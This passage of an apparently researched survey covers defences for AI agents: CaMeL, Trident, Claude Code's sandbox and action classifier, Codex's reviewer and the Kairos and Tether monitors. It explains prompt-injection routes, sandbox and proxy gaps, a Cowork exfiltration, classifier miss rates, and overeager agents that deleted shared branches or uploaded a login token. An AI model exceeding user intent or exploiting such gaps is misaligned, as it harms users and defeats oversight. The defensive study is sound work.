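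The weakness is that the model proposing the changes reads the attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection and recommends having a separate model evaluate updates in isolation. The solver can prove that a change widens the permissions, but it cannot determine whether the user would want that.

*Trident*, from November 2026, has policies written only by a model that the email cannot influence. This model works from the user's request, the administrator's standing rules and the tool definitions, and finishes before the agent reads any untrusted text. A second model plans and a third reads. In *Trident*'s example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice. The policy allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a vendor record, and the monitor fills in the account once the agent has looked up the vendor. The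 email can influence which of the three vendors on file the agent pays, but it cannot supply an account number.

The planner learns about the email only through questions with a limited set of answers, and the monitor charges log₂ *n* bits for a question with *n* possible answers. Asking whether the email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and asking which of three vendors sent it costs about 1.58. If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for signals such as a failed call, then

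number of action sequences an attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β+σ)

For the two questions about the invoice, the bound is 2^2.58, or six. Real tasks need many more questions. The median run on *Trident*'s harder tests used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The theorem is sound, but a bound that large gives little protection. The budgets never ran out, so *Trident* credits its results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

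Those tests have 45 tasks, and 43 leave part of the plan to outside content. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of them and *Trident* completed 60.7%. Under attack, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74%, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and at most 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. Progent let through 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks when every update was approved. *Trident* asked for approval about once per attacked run and cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

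CaMeL's poor score had other causes besides the fixed plan. It completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, a policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data. More permissive policies might have allowed some of those runs to succeed, at some risk. In another 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract the information required by the plan.

For some requests, such as "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish Jane's wishes from an attacker's, so the user has to decide.

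### Who writes the policies

Even for predictable work, policies are easy to get wrong, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes. The administrator has to foresee which payments are legitimate. *Trident* offers a partial answer. It replaced its handwritten standing rules with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task policy or an approval for all writing. The share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%. But the user had to answer slightly more requests, and if the user approved everything, 5.8% of attacks succeeded instead of 4.1%.

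CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as "pay each invoice once." CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as a payment without an earlier approval. It returns any such path to the planner, which can try again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

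*Agenra* keeps a running count instead. Its monitor uses up a permission before the tool runs, so a payment that fails halfway cannot lead to a second one under the same permission. Its developers also programmed a comparable task, sending a report once to one recipient, on CaMeL's policy engine. Both versions passed the same tests. The CaMeL version was shorter, at 70 lines to *Agenra*'s 116, but it had thirteen branches to *Agenra*'s three, which left more places to make a mistake.

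Limiting how many times a permission can be used creates a problem when someone revises the rules. Suppose the accounts assistant may make one payment to a printer and one to a paper supplier, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. The vendor then widens the printer's permission to cover both firms. A payment to the paper supplier now uses up the widened permission, which blocks the legitimate payment to the printer. The paper supplier could also receive a second payment under its own permission. *Agenra* can certify that a revision still allows every sequence of calls that the old rules permitted. In a test with 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that did not. The certificate does not establish that the new rules are safe, since raising a limit from one payment to two also preserves every old sequence.

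Rules can be worth writing even when nobody is attacking. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. They added four short checks that looked up the booking before each change and returned the reason for any refusal, so that the agent could try something else.

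The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, and the gain was barely larger than its margin of error. One check, on whether a booking qualified for cancellation, produced almost all of the smaller model's improvement and was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the shop's rules.

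## Claude Code: permission prompts, a sandbox and a classifier for actions

CaMeL works best when a model can write its whole plan before it reads anything, but a programming agent rarely can. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and testing software, chooses its next step based on the code and error messages it has just read. Its most powerful tool is the shell, which runs almost any command on the user's computer and so can fix a bug, delete a folder or upload a file of passwords. Anthropic first restricted the shell with permission prompts. It added a sandbox in October 2025 and, in March 2026, a classifier that judges actions.

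### Permission prompts

At first, Claude Code let the model read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. A few harmless commands were exempt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains that asking the user was practical only because the average user was a developer, who could read a shell command and judge its risk.

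Within weeks, Anthropic noticed "approval fatigue". The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. They approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The August announcement also describes a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on a practice project, so they may have been less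 careful than people are with their own files, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate was lower later in a session.

Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. These rules often covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in effect approved every command, because a Python script can do whatever a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

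People rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to pay more attention when asked fewer, larger questions.

Prompts can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's files take effect before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could start a program. A developer who downloaded the project only to review it could run an attacker's code before seeing the first prompt. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before acting on such settings.

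### The sandbox

The sandbox replaces many permission prompts with two limits, one on files and one on the network. Claude Code runs Claude's shell commands inside a restricted environment that the operating system provides (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). Under the defaults that Anthropic documented in May 2026, the operating system blocked commands from writing outside the project folder but let them read nearly everything on the computer.

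A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host against a list of approved hosts, and in the original design it prompted the user about any new host.

Both limits also apply to every program that the command starts. Suppose Claude runs a project's tests, and the test script starts an installer containing malicious code that tries to contact an unknown server. The declared tool call was only "run the tests", but the installer inherits the sandbox's limits, so its request has to go through the proxy.

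Neither limit is much use without the other. A hijacked agent with open network access could read the user's login keys and send them away, and one with open file access could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox to get a network connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, since commands that stay within the limits don't need approval. The remaining prompts would mostly be for commands that cross a limit.

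In the same announcement, Anthropic promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", but its documentation describes limits to that isolation. The sandbox covers shell commands, while Claude Code's file-editing tools and any local tool servers the user has connected run directly on the computer. The proxy normally checks only the name of the host and can't read encrypted traffic, so approving a site where anyone can store files also creates a way to send data out. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled that option.

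Files written in the sandbox can also take effect outside it later. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with access to certain configuration files could leave settings there that run unsandboxed the next time Claude Code starts. Outside researchers have found gaps where trusted programs act on files the agent wrote. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) describes a related flaw involving Claude Code's own file tool.

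A network limit can work as designed and still allow data theft. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, whose network access is limited to a list of approved hosts. The list had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside report showed that a planted file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The limit allowed the upload because every request went to an approved address. Anthropic then changed the proxy to pass only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

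### Auto mode

Auto mode sends most of the remaining permission requests to a classifier instead of the user. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster.

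Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately approves reading, searching and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control. It also follows the user's rules but suspends any that are broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. In the March version, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, with a long set of instructions.

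The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

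In March, the classifier received only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removed Claude's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It removed the results of tool calls because they might contain an attacker's text. A separate probe scans those results for planted instructions before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

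This protects the classifier but also hides from it where things came from. If Claude cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in a search result or invented it. CaMeL's labels would distinguish the two cases.

The classifier also needs a definition of which destinations count as outside. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the online repositories linked to it when the session started. Users can add their company's code hosts, storage and internal websites in ordinary sentences, which Anthropic recommends writing "the way you would describe your infrastructure to a new engineer". These descriptions are easy to write, but the language model that interprets them could misread them. Claude Code ignores trust descriptions in a project's own settings files, because an attacker could supply them along with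 the project.

The user's request can extend what the classifier allows, but only if it is specific. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes Claude to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. In August, Anthropic also described a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

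### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
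| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages decide against it, so the second stage can release actions but never stop new ones. It therefore cuts false alarms and adds misses. If *r* is the share of the first stage's alarms that the second stage releases, then

false alarms: 8.5% × (1 − r) = 0.4%, so r ≈ 95%

overeager actions missed: 6.6% + 93.4% × r = 17%, so r ≈ 11%

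The second stage let through about 95% of the actions that had been wrongly flagged and 11% of those rightly flagged. This is a good trade-off if most flagged actions are harmless, as they are in ordinary work. The second stage prevents 810 needless interruptions per 10,000 calls.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

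The 17% figure means the classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The rise from 6.6% to 17% comes from only five or six actions, so its size is uncertain. Its direction is certain because the second stage can only release actions.

The interval doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from how Anthropic collected the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval,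 about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to attempts that Anthropic generated.

A miss rate applies to each attempt, and an agent can try again after a block. If three dangerous attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Claude usually tries something safer after a block, but the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to stop the agent after a few blocks.

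Anthropic published further tests in August, when it was arguing that auto mode should be the default. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. This is strong evidence that the classifier is better than a bored person at spotting an obviously dangerous command. The results are weaker evidence of how well it handles the harder problem of consent, which had caused most of the misses in March.

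Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. People choose their own mode and may use different ones for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks, but in a set that Apollo kept secret, the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

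### Best-effort checks and enforced limits

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like an ordinary task, but one of its steps sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that a defence based on the user's intentions could not help, because the instruction had come from the user.

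A network limit could have stopped the theft without any judgement about intentions, because the server was not on the approved list. With the sandbox's documented defaults, that limit would probably have been the only obstacle, since commands could read most of the computer. The classifier's later rule against sending secrets outside might also catch such a prompt, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does.

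Anthropic's documentation therefore calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It may misclassify a cleverly worded or unusual command, and nobody can list in advance which commands it will get wrong. The operating system applies fixed rules, so it blocks writes to a forbidden folder however the command is worded and whatever the user said. These rules are predictable, but they can't distinguish a useful edit inside the project from a destructive one.

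Claude Code also has deny rules, which block a matching command before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends them for actions that must never happen. They are predictable too, but whether a rule matches depends on how the command is written. Anthropic warns that a similar rule, which asks the user before any command that starts with "git push", misses some other ways of writing the same command. A boundary that the user only states in conversation is weaker still. The classifier normally enforces an instruction such as "don't deploy yet", but may lose it when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

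According to the May 2026 documentation, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without it. The classifier fails more safely, because Claude Code refuses the action if the classifier returns no usable answer.

Claude Code's sandbox can be bypassed even when it works correctly. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, and a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can lead that process to make an exception. The first version of Cowork had no such process, because Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge shell commands. But a fault in the virtual machine then made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

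### The defaults by December 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, recent versions started in auto mode on every plan when a person was using the terminal or the VS Code editor. Unattended runs started in manual mode, and Claude Code refused any call that needed approval unless someone had arranged the approval in advance. The default classifier model had changed to Claude Sonnet 5, and the classifier also read the project's file of standing instructions. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also adopt auto mode.

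The sandbox is still off unless users or their employers turn it on, and it does not run natively on Windows. When it is used with auto mode, the classifier helps decide what the sandbox allows. Claude states which hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the proxy opens only those hosts for that one command. The proxy firmly enforces this narrow limit, but the limit is set by the classifier's best-effort judgement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

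### How OpenAI's Codex sets its defaults

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs commands in a sandbox by default. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed defaults that blocked network access and let commands write only to the project and temporary folders. The user had to approve any exception. Codex also kept some configuration folders inside the project read-only, which makes it harder for the agent to leave behind something that a trusted program later runs. Claude Code's auto mode has the classifier check edits to similar folders. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described user-controlled file and network limits, on Windows as well as macOS and Linux.

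OpenAI found the same fatigue among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had approved every command starting with "python". To address this, OpenAI offers an optional second agent that reviews requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, which is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% on real ones. It never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so Codex relies on the sandbox's limits to contain any harm there.

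Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Most of the difference came from the models. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without the classifier, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer was 19.03%, so the test is better evidence for the value of OpenAI's reviewer than for that of Anthropic's classifier.

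## Kairos: a monitor at the edge of the agent's machine

Claude Code and Codex put a sandbox around an agent's commands and send doubtful requests to a reviewer, who has to judge them largely by what the agent declares. *Kairos*, which Kristoffer Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, instead seals the whole agent in a small virtual machine and inspects only the file and network operations that cross the machine's edge. The machine contains the harness, the tools, the memory and every program the agent starts, so its edge is a boundary around the system, well outside the model.

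Kairos doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Its operator can treat the agent as a black box, and the monitor works the same way after the developer updates the agent. CaMeL, by contrast, replaces the ordinary harness with its own, which a customer can't do with a closed product.

### What checks on tool calls miss

A check on tool calls covers only what the agent declares, so a script can get past it. Suppose a project requires the agent to run the tests before it commits code (saves a version to the project's history). If the agent puts the commit in a script and runs it later, a check that looks for commits misses the commit.

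Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ActPlane* to argue for checks in the operating system's kernel, the core program that gives all other programs access to files and the network. They collected 1,361 rules for agents from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. The kernel could enforce about 45% of them: 29% by checking a single event, such as one command, and 16% by tracking the order of events or the movement of data. In a test of compliance with such rules, their kernel monitor resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included filters on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%.

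ActPlane runs in the kernel of the agent's own machine, so an agent that took over the kernel could defeat it. Some of ActPlane's rules also match commands by name, so they miss other programs that do the same job. Kairos runs outside the agent's virtual machine and ignores command names.

### Events and verdicts

Everything that leaves or enters the virtual machine uses one of three channels: the user's working folder, the network, or the terminal where the user gives the task and reads the answer. Hempel and colleagues describe each crossing as an event

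e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

where *ch* is the channel, *dir* the direction (in or out), *op* the operation, *obj* the file or destination, and *v* the content. An agent can change a file with an editing tool, a shell command or a script of its own. In all three cases the monitor records an outgoing write on the file channel, with the same path and content. Temporary files that stay inside the virtual machine produce no events.

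An outgoing event that would be visible outside is an effect. For each one, the monitor chooses a verdict based on everything that has crossed the edge so far:

δ(e₁ … eᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}

Releasing an effect lets it happen. Refusing it suppresses it permanently, and the monitor informs the agent. Deferring it holds it back until a later decision. Hempel and colleagues derive three guarantees from this design:

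1. Every effect that leaves the environment passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These three guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, and they do not depend on the monitor's verdicts. They cover only confinement, so a monitor that let every theft through would still satisfy them.

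### One deferred file

Kairos's main example is a file that may or may not be dangerous. Alice asks an agent to set up a software project, and the agent follows an online guide written by Eve. The guide includes a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so a monitor that blocked them all would disrupt a lot of ordinary work. But if the monitor releases a malicious hook, the hook stays in Alice's project after the agent has finished.

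Kairos defers the write because the policy marks the guide as untrusted. It applies the change to a copy of the working folder that only the agent can see, and leaves Alice's real folder unchanged. The agent continues its task and eventually makes a commit, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside server, and Kairos blocks the request because the policy forbids it.

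This attempt provides the evidence that was missing when the agent wrote the file. The decision oracle, a language model or person who rules on deferred effects, can now discard the hook. If the hook had only reformatted the code, the oracle could have approved it, and the monitor would have merged the staged changes into the real folder.

Hempel and colleagues rely here on an older theoretical result, that a monitor able to hold an action back and insert it later can enforce strictly more rules than one that can only allow an action or stop the program. But waiting helps only if the bad behaviour appears before the end of the task, when the oracle must decide. If a hook had done nothing suspicious by then, the oracle would have to judge it on its content and origin alone.

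### Which effects can wait

| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent gets in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file in the working folder | Stages the change on a copy | A folder in which the change has happened |
| A network request that changes something elsewhere | Stalls the request at the edge | A stand-in reply |
| A network request that fetches information | Gets a decision before sending it | Nothing until the decision |
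| The answer to the user | Does not hold it | |

The accounts assistant's payment would fall in the second row. The assistant would receive a stand-in reply and could file the invoice while the payment waited. The monitor would have to decide on the payment before letting anything that depended on the stand-in leave the machine.

If the oracle then refuses the payment, the monitor can discard the staged files, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context. It therefore tells the agent that the payment never happened and that it should continue with the rest of the task.

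The prototype can hold only one group of linked effects at a time. When another effect needs to be held, the oracle must decide on the first group, so in a busy session it may have to decide before much evidence has appeared.

Other systems stage less than Kairos does. *Cordon* (2026) keeps a provisional copy of local files, but it works at the tool layer. If a tool changes something by a route that *Cordon* doesn't support, *Cordon* either blocks the operation or records that it can't undo the change. The prototype in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) lets an agent try changes on a branch of the file system and abandon them, but it can't undo network effects. The paper recommends holding those effects until the agent commits the branch, which is close to what Kairos does.

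### The policy and the oracle

The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor first refuses any effect that a rule forbids. For every other effect, it checks whether the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. It releases the effect if both checks pass and defers it otherwise.

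For the paper supplier's invoice, the operator could declare the supplier records trusted. A payment to the account on file would then pass the destination check, while a payment to an account number found only in the email would go to the oracle.

The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects with the origin of each value, the trace that led to them, and the untrusted text involved. In the experiments it was a separate language model without tools. If it gave no usable answer, the monitor treated that as a refusal. A person could take its place and could then stop an effect before it became irreversible. Hempel and colleagues suggest that such human review, together with the monitor's complete log, could help companies meet the AI Act's record-keeping and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems.

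The oracle reads the attacker's text, so a prompt injection can mislead it too. But it can release only effects that the policy deferred, and it can't overturn a refusal. The protection this gives depends on the policy. If no rule forbids anything, a misled oracle can release every effect that the policy couldn't approve by itself.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hempel and colleagues first tested Kairos on AgentDojo with three agent models. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, which also served as the oracle.

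| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict version | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 28.3% to 1.3% with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, and from 32.3% to 2.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. Its lead over the undefended GPT-4.1 agent on ordinary tasks was about two tasks in a single run, which is too small to mean much. Its higher completion rate under attack is more interesting. An undefended agent that obeys an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas Kairos's refusal notice includes an instruction to resume it.

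The strict version refuses everything that the full version would defer. It let through about as many attacks as the full version, so the policy evidently provides most of the security. Deferral and the oracle raise task completion from 42.7% to 85.1%. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle approved all but one of the effects it ruled on.

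However, the strict version removes both deferral and the oracle, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of waiting for evidence from the benefit of asking a second model immediately. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that none of their benchmarks includes an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate, which is where waiting should help most.

The second benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it works. With GPT-4o as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with Kairos and 53.3% undefended. Under attack, it completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% undefended, because later steps often needed an effect that the monitor was holding. Progent also let through 1.7% of attacks, but the agent completed only 5.8% of tasks under attack. *AgentDyn*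 describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, so these results are only modest evidence of security.

The third benchmark has a stronger attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the injected text repeatedly, given only how often each version succeeded. One classifier that had stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent let through 28% of the rewritten ones. With the same agent model, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos after six rounds of rewriting, compared with 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% with no defence.

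The attacks that got past Kairos targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Ma and colleagues found such tasks especially vulnerable under other defences too. An attacker who knew how the oracle worked could probably succeed more often, so Hempel and colleagues treat 8.8% as a lower bound for attackers with that knowledge.

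### What the tests left out

The benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so there was no virtual machine to seal. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy could therefore use each tool's name, whether its action was reversible, and which argument contained the destination.

At the edge of a real machine, the monitor gets only paths, addresses and content. A policy limited to these can express fewer rules and would have to defer more decisions to the oracle. The attack rates therefore measure the policy and the oracle under favourable conditions and don't test the virtual machine.

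Hempel and colleagues did measure the speed of the real isolation layer. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs for one step. The oracle adds more overhead, increasing the number of tokens by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack, though CaMeL's increase is several times larger.

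### What the guarantees assume

Kairos confines the agent only if there are no other channels out of the machine and the virtual machine, the host computer and the monitor all work correctly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets the same condition for sandboxes in general, since one unfiltered channel, or one helper tool outside the sandbox, makes the protection incomplete. Kairos also excludes from its scope escapes from the virtual machine and the covert channels that Lampson described.

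The virtual machine is probably the safer part of this assumption. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, but a network proxy it had built itself had failed. Kairos similarly surrounds an established virtual machine with new monitoring code.

Authorization needs a further assumption, because nobody can reliably trace a value through a language model. Kairos instead keeps a list of values from trusted sources and checks whether the text of a value in an effect matches one of them, ignoring capitalization and spaces. If the agent harmlessly rewrites a trusted value, the match fails and the monitor defers the effect, which causes a delay but no harm.

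Failed matches are a bigger problem for sensitive data, because the monitor doesn't recognise the secret and could release it to a destination that the policy allows to receive only public data. The monitor can also lose track of a file's sensitivity if the agent moves the contents elsewhere before reading them. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may follow an attacker's instructions but won't deliberately disguise values. If it does disguise them, only the confinement guarantees still hold.

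### The link to the model provider

Most of the strongest models run on a provider's servers, so a sealed agent has to send its context out of the virtual machine at every step. Kairos treats this link as internal. It decrypts and logs the traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider does not collude with the attacker. In effect, the system's boundary includes both the virtual machine and the provider's servers, although the monitor does not control the servers.

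This can be unsafe even if the provider is honest. In the Claude Cowork incident, the documents reached an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers without Anthropic colluding. Kairos's prototype would presumably release the same upload as traffic to the provider. All three guarantees would still formally hold, because by definition the documents would never have left the inside.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address is a "capability grant", since it permits every function the address offers. It put the fix inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. An operator of Kairos could similarly narrow the internal link by exempting only requests to the model that carry the session's own credentials and sending all other traffic to the provider through the monitor.

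That would not cover tools the provider runs, such as Anthropic's hosted web search, because a monitor on the user's machine can inspect only the exchange with the model. Text from a confidential file could reach a search engine in a query without producing a separate event at the edge of the virtual machine.

One product can have both kinds of edge. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes a version of Claude Desktop that companies can use with another firm's inference service. That firm runs the web searches, but the application can fetch pages only from hosts on the sandbox's approved list. A customer who tightened the list would restrict fetching but not searching.

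For a hosted model, Kairos's first guarantee covers only the effects that start on the agent's machine. The operator has to switch off the provider's tools or rely on the provider to monitor them. The operator could avoid this problem by running the model inside the virtual machine, but only if they can obtain the weights.

### Tether's verified policies

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) draws a smaller boundary, around each command. The system, developed largely at Google DeepMind, runs a proposed command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It records the command's system calls (requests to the kernel) and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file. Tether keeps the changes if the policy allows every action and otherwise discards them.

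Tether attaches a label to each file and updates it as data move. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The copy changes the report's label:

label(report) = label(inventory) = Sensitive

The policy allows the agent to upload only files labelled Public, so Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second. The rule still works even if the agent first passes the inventory through several temporary files.

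The policies are written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. For a policy with 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enter the agent's context if none were there at the start. A hosted model receives the context, so this property would also keep Secret data off the link to the model provider. Data with the lower label Sensitive can still enter the context.

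The proofs cover the eleven abstract actions but not the translation from system calls into those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The tests exposed gaps in the tracing, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. Tether also relies on the host's kernel, whereas Kairos's virtual machine has its own.

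Tether can't wait for evidence as long as Kairos can. It would have to accept or discard Eve's hook when the command that wrote the hook finished, before any commit had run it. If Tether accepted the hook, it could still block the later theft of a key labelled Secret, but the hook would remain in Alice's project.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of programming agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it was given Tether's policy as text, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also slightly fewer harmful ones (89.2%).

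This comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether can model every action, and because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs. They report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can't be judged without understanding the content, as when an agent puts malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. Tether can't yet follow the data in runs that use databases or leave programs running in the background, but it can block the operation or ask the user.

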